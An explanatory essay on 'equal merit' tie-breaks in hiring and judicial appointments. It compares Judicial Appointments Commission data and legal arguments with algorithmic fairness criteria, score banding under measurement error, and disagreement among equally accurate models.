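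The pattern was already present in 2015–16, when ethnic minority candidates made up 16% of applicants across all posts, 10% of those shortlisted and 9% of those recommended. That year the Law Society Gazette reported Bar Council figures for recorders, who are part-time judges, showing that white applicants had a one in ten chance of success and ethnic minority applicants one in 33.

A rough calculation shows that the tie-break can do little about a gap of this size. The JAC's percentages for 2024–25 imply about 4,400 applications for legal posts, including about 1,200 from ethnic minority candidates. At their 6% success rate, about 70 of these candidates were recommended. At the white candidates' rate, about 130 would have been, a difference of about 60. The tie-break produced six recommendations across all posts, and some of those may have gone to white women.

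The JAC prefers to compare recommendations with the pool of eligible lawyers. Ethnic minority lawyers made up 15% of that pool in 2024–25 and received 17% of recommendations, slightly more than their proportionate share. They apply in unusually large numbers, which lowers their success rate per application. However, eligibility is a broad measure, since it typically requires only five years' experience, while applicants for such posts have about 18 on average, and the more experienced part of the profession is less diverse. The figures do not show whether ethnic minority applicants have less experience than white applicants, or whether the tests put them at a disadvantage for some other reason.

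The JAC has looked for the cause in its tests. An analysis it commissioned in 2018 found that, in legal exercises, the steepest falls for under-represented groups came at the online qualifying test. The JAC has since changed how it weights the test's parts, published answers to its practice test and adjusted the default time limit. A better test could help every candidate the old one underrated, while a tie-break helps only those who score exactly at the cut-off.

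Support for candidates may also do more than the tie-break. The JAC's outreach programme began in September 2020, and by March 2026 it had helped 159 people who received 218 recommendations between them. The tie-break accounts for about 94 over roughly the same period. This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because former commissioners choose who takes part and some participants would have succeeded anyway.

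The overall gap for women has closed. In 2024–25, women made up 49% of applicants for legal posts and 52% of those recommended, though only 38% of those recommended as circuit judges, a more senior post. The tie-break may still help women at that level. It does not directly help solicitors, who made up 56% of applicants but 37% of recommendations, because the JAC applies it only to sex and race.

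The JAC has considered adding disability to the equal merit tie-break. In Legal Futures' *JAC explores adding disability to 'equal merit' tie-breaker*, Lord Justice Warby, then the JAC's vice-chair, called the statistics on disabled lawyers "a little weak and deficient", partly because many people do not declare a disability. The JAC has since reviewed the rule, and its board agreed that there was enough data to consider the change. By July 2026 the JAC had not decided whether to make the change, and expected to return to the question during 2026–27.

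### Laboratory evidence on small preferences

A preference can also affect who applies, which counts of broken ties do not measure. Balafoutas and Sutter (2012) tested this effect in *Affirmative Action Policies Promote Women and Do Not Harm Efficiency in the Laboratory*. Participants in groups of three men and three women solved simple sums against the clock. They chose between being paid for each correct answer and entering a tournament with two winners per group.

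Some groups competed without any intervention. The others faced one of four:

- a quota, under which at least one of the two winners had to be a woman;
- one extra point for every woman;
- two extra points for every woman;
- a second competition if no woman won the first.

All four interventions led more women to enter the tournament. Participants performed at least as well with the interventions as without them, during the competition and afterwards. A likely explanation is that some capable women had been staying out, so the interventions enlarged the pool of strong competitors.

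None of the four was a pure tie-break. Giving women one extra point comes closest, because a woman who solved as many sums as a man would finish ahead of him. But a woman who solved one fewer sum would also draw level with him, whereas under a tie-break she would still finish behind. The experiment supports the claim that a small, guaranteed advantage can encourage women to compete, but it did not test whether a preference that applies only to exact ties would be enough.

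The effect would probably be weaker at the JAC. Women in the experiment knew they would get the extra point, whereas the JAC tells candidates only that it may use its preference, and few of them will be tied at the cut-off. Applications have become more diverse since the rule began, with ethnic minority candidates rising from 16% of all applicants in 2015–16 to 30% of applicants for legal posts in 2025–26. But the mix of posts was different, the legal profession had changed and the JAC had greatly expanded its outreach, so these figures do not show what effect the tie-break had.

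### Whether a tie-break is positive action at all

One argument is that a true tie-break should not be called positive action. If two candidates are equally good, the employer cannot choose between them on merit and has to use something else, such as a coin toss or the date of application. Choosing the candidate from the under-represented group therefore does not disadvantage anyone with a better claim. On this view, the rule preserves formal equality but does almost nothing for substantive equality, because a candidate who scores lower through poor preparation still loses.

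The other candidate loses more than the first half of the argument implies. A coin toss would have given that person an even chance, which the preference removes because of sex or race. Under the JAC's own procedure, two tied white men get another interview or test to show who is better, while a white man tied with a woman may lose to her without one. Without an exception in the law, this preference would be direct discrimination.

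The argument would also exclude mentoring and preparation courses from positive action, since they do not override merit either. Yet they count as positive action because employers direct them at a disadvantaged or under-represented group.

In 2021–22 the tie-break rule put 183 people through to the next stage of competitions they might otherwise have left. A place on a shortlist is a real opportunity, but that result depended on large tests that produced many identical scores. In 2024–25 the same rule, under the same legal power, advanced 32 people, and most of the gap between ethnic minority and white applicants remained.

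## How the tie-break compares with formal fairness criteria

A strict tie-break never lets a lower score beat a higher one, so it did little about the gap at the Judicial Appointments Commission. Computer scientists have proposed stronger rules, called fairness criteria, for systems that score people. These are mathematical conditions on a model's scores or decisions, such as equal selection rates for men and women. A developer can check a finished system against a criterion or train the system to satisfy it. Some criteria can force an employer to choose the lower-scored of two candidates, which a tie-break cannot do. Others rule out the tie-break because they forbid any preference between equals.

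In the formulas below, P(selected | woman) means the proportion of female applicants the system selects. Adding a word after the bar narrows the group, so P(selected | woman, qualified) is the proportion of qualified female applicants it selects.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in each group:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

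The formula for demographic parity does not include merit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that an organisation could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had already described in *Fairness Through Awareness* how this might happen. A firm facing audits of its interview numbers invites enough minority candidates but takes little care to find the strongest, and their poor results then seem to justify not hiring them. A tie-break does not permit this, because the preferred candidate has to be as good as the rejected one.

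Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead. This criterion requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group, and also among the unqualified members:

P(selected | woman, qualified) = P(selected | man, qualified)

P(selected | woman, unqualified) = P(selected | man, unqualified)

A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the first line. "Qualified" here refers to the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as good performance after a year in the job. An employer learns this only later, and usually never learns it about the people it rejected.

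Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 places. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and a perfect predictor identifies them all. Selecting on merit fills the places with those 100 people. This satisfies equalised odds, because every qualified applicant gets in and no unqualified applicant does. It fails demographic parity, because the selection rates are 60% for men and 40% for women.

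To satisfy parity and still fill every place, the employer must take 50 men and 50 women. Only 40 women are qualified, so ten unqualified women replace ten qualified men. No tie-break could do that, because the predictor has shown that the ten women are less qualified than the ten men. The employer could also reach parity by taking 40 qualified people from each group and leaving 20 places empty, but then 20 men would lose a job without any woman benefiting. Weerts and colleagues noted in 2023 that some fairness algorithms equalise groups by taking benefits away from the better-off one, which runs against EU case law.

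With 100 places, the tie-break changes nothing because the places go to exactly the 100 qualified applicants. With only 80 places, all 100 are tied, and the employer needs some way of choosing among them.

| Places | Rule | Men selected | Women selected | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Merit | 60 | 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| 100 | Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
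| 80 | Merit, then a lottery | 48 (average) | 32 (average) | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| 80 | Merit, then a tie-break for women | 40 | 40 | 40 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

The lottery gives every qualified applicant an 80% chance, which satisfies equalised odds. The tie-break violates equalised odds because it selects all the qualified women but only two-thirds of the qualified men. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) proves more generally that when there are more qualified people than places, equal selection rates among them require each group to receive places in proportion to its number of qualified members. An employer could prefer a woman in one tie and a man in the next without breaking equalised odds, but could not prefer women every time.

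The tie-break also produces demographic parity here, with 40 people selected from each group, but only because of the numbers in this example. With 90 places, it would select 50 men and 40 women. Demographic parity permits preferences between candidates of equal or unequal merit, as long as both groups are selected at the same rate.

The example treats merit as yes-or-no. In practice, some of the 100 applicants would be much better than others, so an employer could not call them all equal, just as Cheshire Police could not with its own applicants.

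### Scores that mean the same in each group

Real predictors make mistakes, and employers see scores instead of certain answers. Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. For every score r:

P(qualified | woman, score r) = P(qualified | man, score r) = r

Among people who score 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men should turn out to be qualified. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that this condition justifies treating people with the same score alike. Without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat them differently.

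A tie-break based on learned scores depends on calibration. If women who scored 0.7 had a 70% chance of being qualified and men with the same score had an 80% chance, choosing a woman over a man with that score would not be breaking a tie. Calibration constrains only the scores, not how the employer uses them, so it never requires choosing a lower-scored candidate and it permits any preference between candidates with equal scores.

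Calibration conflicts with other fairness criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues considered two conditions closely related to equalised odds: qualified people should have the same average score in each group, and so should unqualified people. They proved that a system can meet both conditions and calibration only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups contain the same proportion of qualified people.

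Changing the 60/40 example shows why. Suppose the predictor can give only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3:

- At 0.8 there are 60 men, of whom 48 are qualified, and 20 women, of whom 16 are qualified.
- At 0.3 there are 40 men, of whom 12 are qualified, and 80 women, of whom 24 are qualified.

The scores are calibrated, because among both men and women, 80% of those who scored 0.8 and 30% of those who scored 0.3 are qualified. An employer with 80 places selects everyone who scored 0.8. This treats equal scores equally, but it selects 80% of the qualified men and only 40% of the qualified women. Qualified men score 0.70 on average, and qualified women score 0.50.

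To equalise those two percentages and fill the 80 places, the employer would have to reject about 19 men who scored 0.8 and take 19 women who scored 0.3. It would then select about 54% of the qualified people in each group. The number of qualified people among the 80 would fall from 64 to about 54. Equal opportunity can therefore require an employer to choose candidates with much lower scores, and so can equalised odds, which includes the equal opportunity requirement.

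There is a good argument for accepting some of that loss. More than half of the qualified women score 0.3 because the model is bad at recognising them, and without a correction they lose out because of its mistakes. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion moves this burden to the organisation making the decisions, which can reduce it by collecting better information. A tie-break would not help a woman who scored 0.3, however good she was, and it gives the employer no incentive to collect better information.

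### Equal chances for equal candidates

The criteria so far compare groups. Dwork and colleagues instead compare individuals, on the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their criterion, individual fairness, applies to every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people, x and y, are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives x's chance of each possible outcome under the system, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. When the only outcomes are selection and rejection, D is the difference between their chances of selection. If d(x, y) is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

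Individual fairness requires candidates with similar qualifications to have similar chances of selection, so two equally qualified candidates must have identical chances. A tie-break that always favours the woman gives her a 100% chance and the man none, which is the largest possible breach. A coin toss satisfies the criterion because it gives each of them a 50% chance.

Ordinary cut-offs also do badly on individual fairness, because a candidate one mark short has no chance of a place while a candidate on the mark is certain of one. Individual fairness can therefore require an employer to give a lower-scored candidate a real chance, although it never requires the employer to choose that person. It can also conflict with demographic parity. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, if the unadjusted predictions do not already satisfy parity,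 the most accurate model that satisfies it will violate individual fairness under certain conditions. Loosening the limit on how fast outcomes may change between similar people does not remove the conflict.

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a criterion closer to the everyday idea of merit. A system satisfies meritocratic fairness if it never favours a worse candidate over a better one. In their formal version, for any two candidates i and j:

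P(i selected) > P(j selected) only if merit(i) > merit(j)

The tie-break satisfies the verbal version because the candidate it favours is not worse. It violates the formula, which allows a higher chance only for strictly greater merit. With 80 places in the 60/40 example, the tie-break gives qualified women a 100% chance and equally qualified men a 67% chance if the employer draws lots among the men. A lottery among all the tied candidates gives everyone an 80% chance and satisfies the formula.

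Meritocratic fairness never requires an employer to prefer someone who is actually worse, but it can let a lower-scored candidate win because scores are only estimates of merit. The algorithm in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, fills the last places at random from candidates it cannot reliably tell apart.

A one-sided version of the criterion, mentioned in the same paper, protects the better candidate only if they belong to a chosen group. If the group is women, a woman who is at least as good as a man must have at least as high a chance of selection. This version permits the tie-break, but it also lets an employer prefer a worse woman to a better man, so it would permit the ten replacements that demographic parity required.

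A smaller change fits the tie-break better. It keeps the protection for both groups but applies it only when one candidate is strictly better:

If merit(i) > merit(j), then P(i selected) ≥ P(j selected)

This condition does not apply to equals, so the employer may toss a coin or prefer one group.

Neither choice lowers the standard of the people selected. *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026) compares two sets of people by ranking each from best to worst. One set "merit-dominates" the other if it is at least as large and each of its members scores at least as high as the person at the same rank in the other set. If a man and a woman are tied on 80 for the last of three places, the selected candidates' scores are 90, 85 and 80 whichever of them gets it. In the 60/40 example with 100 places, the parity selection scores lower than the merit selection at every rank from the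 91st down.

The choice between a lottery and a tie-break therefore depends on whether equally qualified candidates are owed equal chances, not on merit. One defence of the tie-break is that equally qualified women do not have equal chances, because panels tend to favour men in close calls. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in *Marschall*, according to a summary in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Poe, 2023). The defence is weaker for software, because a program that draws lots does not favour men. An employer that automated the tie-break would have to justify it more by the group's disadvantage or under-representation outside the draw.

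### Minimum shares and separate cut-offs

Recruiters who search online usually see a ranked list and may stop after the first page, so several fairness methods set a minimum share for a group at every point in the list. FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) bases the minimum on a statistical test. If the target is 40% women, the test uses a random list in which each position has a 40% chance of going to a woman. Such a list would have no women in the first five positions only about 8% of the time. That is below the 10% limit in the paper's example, so a recruiter's list needs at least one woman by fifth place and, by the same reasoning, two by ninth place.

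The researchers illustrated the rule with searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In the results for copywriters, the first woman appeared in seventh place, so the list broke the rule. The list for economists had a woman in first place but no others in the top ten, so it broke the rule too.

Zehlike and colleagues' algorithm builds a new list from the top. It picks the best remaining woman when one is needed to meet a quota, and otherwise picks the best remaining candidate of either sex. If the best man and the best woman are equally good, it puts the woman first. The algorithm therefore includes a tie-break, but its quota can also override merit. They prove that only candidates outside the protected group can lose out under the quota, either by ranking below someone less qualified or by missing the list.

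LinkedIn adopted a stricter minimum, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). The minimum is the target share multiplied by the length of the list, rounded down, so a 40% target for women requires two women in the top five and four in the top ten. In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without a significant change in LinkedIn's business measures, and the company extended the method to all users of its Recruiter product. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but business measures do not track whether anyone lost a place to a lower-scored candidate.

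Minimum shares have the same limitation as demographic parity because they depend on how many people from each group are selected. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) improves the statistical test for cases in which an employer selects a large part of a small pool. In the 60/40 example, this test would flag the merit selection as unfair, because 100 names drawn at random from 100 men and 100 women would include 40 women or fewer less than 1% of the time. The test cannot account for the fact that only 40 women were qualified.

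*A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), an unpublished draft, is technically closer to the tie-break because it starts from a ranking that already contains ties. A method that only reordered people within those ties would never place a lower-scoring person above a higher-scoring one.

Separate cut-offs are another way to change a group's selection rate. If an employer accepted men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 65, a woman with 66 would get in and a man with 69 would not. Hardt and colleagues use such cut-offs to achieve equalised odds without retraining the model, sometimes adding a random draw at the boundary. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the employer would need such draws, accepting every woman who scored 0.8 and about a quarter of the women who scored 0.3, but only about two-thirds of the men who scored 0.8.

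### Whether fairness-constrained hiring is lawful

Some vendors of hiring software already alter their training data or methods to bring groups' selection rates closer together. Poe argues that this probably breaches EU law. In Poe's view, a system trained to equalise results never makes the objective assessment of each candidate that EU judges require before a tie-break. Its training makes it undervalue some people's qualifications and overvalue others', so two equal scores do not show a real tie. It also applies the preference automatically, which EU judges do not allow.

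The argument is hard to answer when an employer imposes demographic parity in the 60/40 example, because the ten women are less qualified, by the employer's own measure, than the men they replace. The argument also works against equalised odds when an employer has to pass over men who scored 0.8 for women who scored 0.3.

Poe goes further and expects criteria in the equalised odds and calibration families to be just as unlawful as parity, but this is too broad. With a perfect predictor, selecting on merit satisfies equalised odds without preferring anyone. Calibration does not determine whom an employer selects, and it makes equal scores better evidence of equal merit.

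Weerts and colleagues, who gave the best reply in their 2024 paper, agree with much of the case against quotas. They too expect judges to reject criteria that require treating people with similar scores differently, if those scores measure merit adequately. But they think judges might accept a narrow tie-break, for example between candidates whose scores differ by at most 0.05, provided individual circumstances can still change the result.

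They disagree with Poe that the unadjusted score is a neutral starting point. A model trained on managers' ratings that understate women's work will underrate women. Correcting it is then a way to avoid discrimination, so the strict limits on positive action should not apply. In the 60/40 example, the finding that only 40 women are qualified might be wrong, and the true number might be 50.

This reply is convincing for biased data, but it doesn't show that demographic parity is the right remedy. Weerts and colleagues themselves warn that equalising selection rates does not identify the people the bias affected, and that bias may explain only part of the gap. An employer that imposed parity would choose ten women from the 60 the model rated unqualified, without knowing whether the model had misjudged those ten.

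Both papers discuss EU law, and neither British tribunal ruling involved scoring software, so whether the same arguments would succeed in Britain remains open.

### Which idea of equality each criterion serves

Meritocratic fairness is the closest to formal equality, since it compares people by merit and ignores their group. Calibration also fits formal equality, because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Demographic parity is usually grouped with substantive equality, because it requires equal results even when groups start from different positions. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues similarly link individual fairness to "equality" and group fairness to "equity", which may mean treating people with similar qualifications differently.

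Equalised odds is harder to classify. It protects qualified members of each group from a model that recognises them less well, which goes beyond applying one cut-off to everyone. But Weerts and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that using it to distribute a benefit means accepting the status quo. In the 60/40 example, that means accepting the difference between 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women, even if unequal schooling caused it.

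Poe disputes the link between parity and substantive equality. In Poe's view, substantive equality of opportunity means helping people gain qualifications before they compete, such as through training, while parity is equality of outcome, a shortcut that skips this help. For the applicant who had never seen a numerical reasoning test, Poe's approach would favour free preparation over an adjusted result.

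Parity can also serve formal equality. If a gap in selection rates comes from biased measurement, closing it means judging people by the same standard, and Weerts and colleagues describe correcting such bias as close to formal equality. An employer can also treat a lack of parity as a warning sign without requiring equal selection rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a measure equivalent to parity in its framework for assessing discrimination. The claimants in *Essop* used unequal pass rates in much the same way.

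Individual fairness can support either formal equality or an allowance for unequal preparation, depending on how one measures the distance between people. If distance means the difference in test scores, the coached applicant with 70 and the uncoached applicant with 64 are six points apart, and the criterion supports formal equality. Dwork and colleagues suggest that one could adjust the measure where unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of another. The distance between the two applicants might then be zero, and treating like cases alike would mean allowing for the coaching. However, they would not be equally qualified under section 159 merely because their preparation was unequal.

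## When two learned scores count as equal

Fairness criteria such as meritocratic fairness compare candidates as if their true merit were known. A screening tool only estimates merit, and whether two estimates match depends largely on how the tool reports them.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have learned scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer compares the last applicant selected with the first one rejected. If the tool reports six decimal places, the chance that these two have the same score is about one in 2,000. With three decimal places the chance is 37%, and with two it is 90%. The applicants' merit is the same in all three cases, so the chance of a tie rises only because the scores are rounded more coarsely.

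An employer that wants to use the tie-break with a scoring tool therefore needs a test for when to ignore a difference. It could treat two people as equal if:

- their scores match after rounding;
- the gap between their scores is below a fixed tolerance;
- the gap is small enough to be measurement error;
- equally accurate models disagree about which of them ranks higher.

### Rounding and fixed tolerances

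Rounding is easy to apply, but it can ignore a larger gap while counting a smaller one. At two decimal places, 0.706 and 0.714 both become 0.71, so the employer treats them as equal despite a gap of 0.008. But 0.714 and 0.716 count as different, although they are only 0.002 apart. Rounding also discards information the employer already has. After the tribunal refused to accept that Cheshire Police's 127 candidates were equal, an employer would need a good reason for stopping at two decimal places.

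Some tools give coarse scores from the start. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, compared two kinds of system that scored CVs on the same seven questions, such as how many of the required skills a CV shows. General-purpose language models had to pick one level for each answer. Decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, could divide their answer between levels. The skills question has five levels and normally counts for 30 points out of 100, so a language model can score it only in steps of 7.5 points. A decision model that gives 60% to one level and 40% to the level below produces a score between the two. Ul Haq and colleagues found that the language models' coarser scales caused more ties at the cut-off. Such ties depend partly on the answer format, so an employer could create or remove them by changing it.

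A fixed tolerance avoids the oddity of rounding because it applies to the gap between the scores. Weerts and colleagues used one when they suggested that judges might accept a tie-break between scores at most 0.05 apart. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an approximate version of meritocratic fairness that similarly tolerates small differences but stops an algorithm from choosing substantially worse options over better ones.

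It is difficult to choose a tolerance, the largest gap at which two scores still count as equal. A gap of 0.05 is small if a tool's scores are spread from 0 to 1, but if nearly everyone scores between 0.70 and 0.80, it is half of that range. Tools also differ in how strictly they mark. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that one language model gave an average score of 4.40 and another 2.42, even though the models agreed strongly on which candidates were better. A tolerance that suits one tool may therefore be far too wide or too narrow for another, and the employer still has to explain why it chose that width.

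### Measurement error and score bands

In 1991 the American psychologists Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed test-score banding, which treats scores as equal when the gap between them could easily be due to measurement error. *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection* (Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg, 1998) describes the method and its purpose. Selecting strictly from the top score down often excludes members of minority groups. Because everyone within a band counts as equally qualified, an employer can choose among them on other grounds, including diversity.

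The method assumes that each person's score has two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores, so the remaining share, 1 − r, is error. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, the typical error in one person's score is:

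standard error of measurement = s × √(1 − r)

A comparison involves two people, each with their own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, which makes the typical error in the gap larger by a factor of √2:

standard error of the difference = √2 × s × √(1 − r)

The band is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. When two people have the same true score, their observed scores will differ by more than the band only 5% of the time.

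For a test with s = 10 and r = 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.10, or about 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the band is about 8.8. If the numerical reasoning test for the trainee post had these properties, the coached applicant's 70 and the uncoached applicant's 64 would fall within one band.

A less reliable test produces a wider band. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70, that s = 10, and that the band runs down from a top score of 90.

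| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Band | Share of applicants in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 5.5 | 15.2 | 32% |

The band is wider than the standard deviation when reliability is below about 0.87. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* reaches the same conclusion for tests of moderate to low reliability, and warns that such bands are likely to include much of the applicant pool. This gives employers a bad incentive, because a less reliable test lets them call more people equal and apply a group preference more freely.

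### Why a gap inside the band can still matter

Two scores fall within a band when the employer cannot be confident that they reflect a real difference. This does not show that the two people are equal. If one candidate is five points ahead on the test with a reliability of 0.90, the gap is well inside the band of 8.8 points, but it is still some evidence that this candidate is better.

How strong the evidence is can be worked out if true scores and errors both follow a bell curve. Part of any observed gap is likely to be luck, so the best estimate of the true gap is smaller:

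0.90 × 5 = 4.5 points

The uncertainty around that estimate is:

√2 × 10 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 4.24 points

The estimate is therefore 1.06 standard deviations above zero, which means there is an 86% chance that the candidate who is ahead really is better at what the test measures. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Gap in observed scores | Chance that the higher scorer is truly better |
|---|---|
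| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 8.8 | 97% |

The two applicants for the trainee post are six points apart, so the chance that the higher scorer is the better candidate is about 90%. If an employer chose the lower scorer from each of 100 pairs of applicants five points apart, it would pass over the better candidate about 86 times.

*The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) brought together supporters, critics and neutral observers of banding. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that summarises the exchange, Zedeck and Outtz defended banding as a way to account for measurement error and bring in more minority candidates with little loss in performance. Schmidt and Kehoe objected that it ignores real differences in scores. American courts have also heard the argument.

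The supporters are right that a small gap is weak evidence. But the figure of 1.96 comes from scientific research, where it guards against reporting a difference that does not exist. An employer relying on section 159 has to prove that the preferred candidate is as qualified as the other, and failing to prove a difference does not do that. If the employer ignored a gap only when the higher scorer had less than a 60% chance of being truly better, the band on this test would be about 1.2 points. With a limit of 75%, it would be about 3.2 points. Either limit needs a justification, but both are easier to defend as "equal merit" than a band that treats two candidates as equal when there is up to a 97% chance that one is better.

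Requiring proof of equality would be too strict. Even when two people have identical observed scores on this test, there is a 48% chance that their true scores are more than three points apart, and no practical test can rule that out. But if their scores are identical, the employer has no reason, on this evidence, to think that either person is better. A learned score can probably never show more than that, which fits Advocate General Saggio's view that absolute equality between candidates is a fiction.

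Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) argue, drawing on earlier work by Dudek, that the usual standard error of measurement is the wrong measure for deciding whether two scores are equal. The error in estimating a true score from an observed one is s × √(r(1 − r)), where s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the test's reliability. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, this is 3.0 points instead of 3.2, so the choice hardly matters. At a reliability of 0.50, it is 5.0 instead of 7.1.

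Two of the neutral observers questioned whether statistics could settle the matter. Guion thought an organisation should decide according to its goals, since even a statistically significant difference might not matter to it. Murphy considered banding a poor compromise and preferred to make diversity one of the selection criteria. Murphy's approach is more candid, but a British employer that weighed diversity against merit would sometimes choose the less qualified person because of race or sex, which section 159 does not allow.

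### Equal to each neighbour, but not to each other

Suppose three candidates score 80, 74 and 68 on the same test, with a band of 8.8 points. The scores 80 and 74 count as equal because they are six points apart, and so do 74 and 68. But 80 and 68 are 12 points apart, so the employer has to treat the candidate with 80 as better than the one with 68. Equality within a band is therefore intransitive, unlike ordinary equality, where if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

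Because equality here is not transitive, the result can depend on which candidate the employer compares the others with. Only the candidate on 74 counts as equal to the one on 80, but both of the others count as equal to the candidate on 74.

Treating close scores as equal can leave an employer with no consistent choice. Suppose three candidates score 80, 74 and 68, and the employer counts a 6-point gap as a tie but not a 12-point gap. The candidate with 80 is from a well-represented group, the one with 74 is from an under-represented group, and the one with 68 is from the least represented group. If the employer breaks ties in favour of the less represented group, the candidate with 74 beats the one with 80, and the one with 68 beats the one with 74. But the candidate with 80 beats the one with 68 on merit, so whoever gets the job, someone else has a better claim under the employer's rule.

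Schmidt argued in 1991 that this kind of inconsistency made all banding procedures "fatally flawed logically". An employer ignores an eight-point gap inside a band but acts on a one-point gap across its edge, even though the one-point gap is much weaker evidence. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* concedes the inconsistency but denies that it is fatal, because many other systems of measurement and decision-making share it. In school grading, for example, 89 may earn a B and 90 an A. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A student with 89 does not usually lose the A to someone of a different race or sex who scored 82, so an employer using the tie-break should expect to need a better defence of where its band ends.

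One way to restore consistency is to treat everyone in a chain of overlaps alike. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues did this for "bandit" problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains its true value. They call two options linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. The algorithm finds the option whose interval reaches highest and chooses at random among all the options chained to it.

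In the example, each candidate's interval extends 4.4 points either side of their score, so two intervals overlap when the scores are within 8.8 points of each other. The intervals are 75.6 to 84.4 for the candidate with 80, 69.6 to 78.4 for the one with 74, and 63.6 to 72.4 for the one with 68. The middle interval overlaps both of the others, so all three candidates get a one-in-three chance, even though the intervals for 80 and 68 don't overlap and the algorithm could therefore rank 80 above 68.

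The strict version of meritocratic fairness forbids giving anyone a higher chance than a person who may be just as good. The candidates scoring 80 and 74 may be equally good, so they must have equal chances. The same applies to the candidates scoring 74 and 68, so all three must have the same chance.

Chaining is workable for a bandit algorithm because the algorithm keeps collecting results, which narrows the intervals until the chain breaks, but this is slow. Joseph and colleagues proved that the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs to perform well grows with the cube of the number of options, while an ordinary algorithm's grows in proportion to the number of options. Doubling the options therefore makes the fair algorithm take about eight times as long, compared with about twice as long for the ordinary one.

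An employer cannot hire each applicant several times to learn more about them. In a pool of hundreds, neighbouring scores are usually less than a point apart, so a chain of near-equal scores could link the best applicant to the worst. Critics of banding likewise argued that the rule, followed consistently, puts every score in one band. Chaining would then reduce selection to a lottery, and any group preference added to it would decide everything. The tie-break does not require equal chances, so an employer need not extend its band in this way.

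### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Banding usually assumes that everyone's score contains the same amount of error. That is doubtful for a learned score, because a model may score applicants who resemble its training data more consistently than those with unusual careers. Model multiplicity gives a way to check each pair of candidates separately.

Developers can train many models for the same task that are about equally accurate but score individuals differently. To get a different model, they may use a different sample of the records or just change the random numbers that training starts from. Researchers call the set of these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models of a given type whose error is within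 a tolerance, ε, of a satisfactory reference model's.

In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a woman scores 0.90 and a man scores 0.92. Suppose the employer's vendor trains 100 equally accurate models and ranks the two candidates with each. If the man comes first in 53 and the woman in 47, his lead in the original model was mostly an accident of training. If he comes first in 97, his lead is much harder to dismiss, even though the gap is still only 0.02.

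*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a related measure, self-consistency, which is how stable a person's prediction is when developers retrain the model on other samples of the same size. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) uses variation between predictions to decide which unemployed people should enter a lottery for scarce job-search help and training, and compares this with a lottery among people close to the cut-off. The two methods can select different people, because someone near the cut-off may have a very stable score and someone further from it may have an unstable one.

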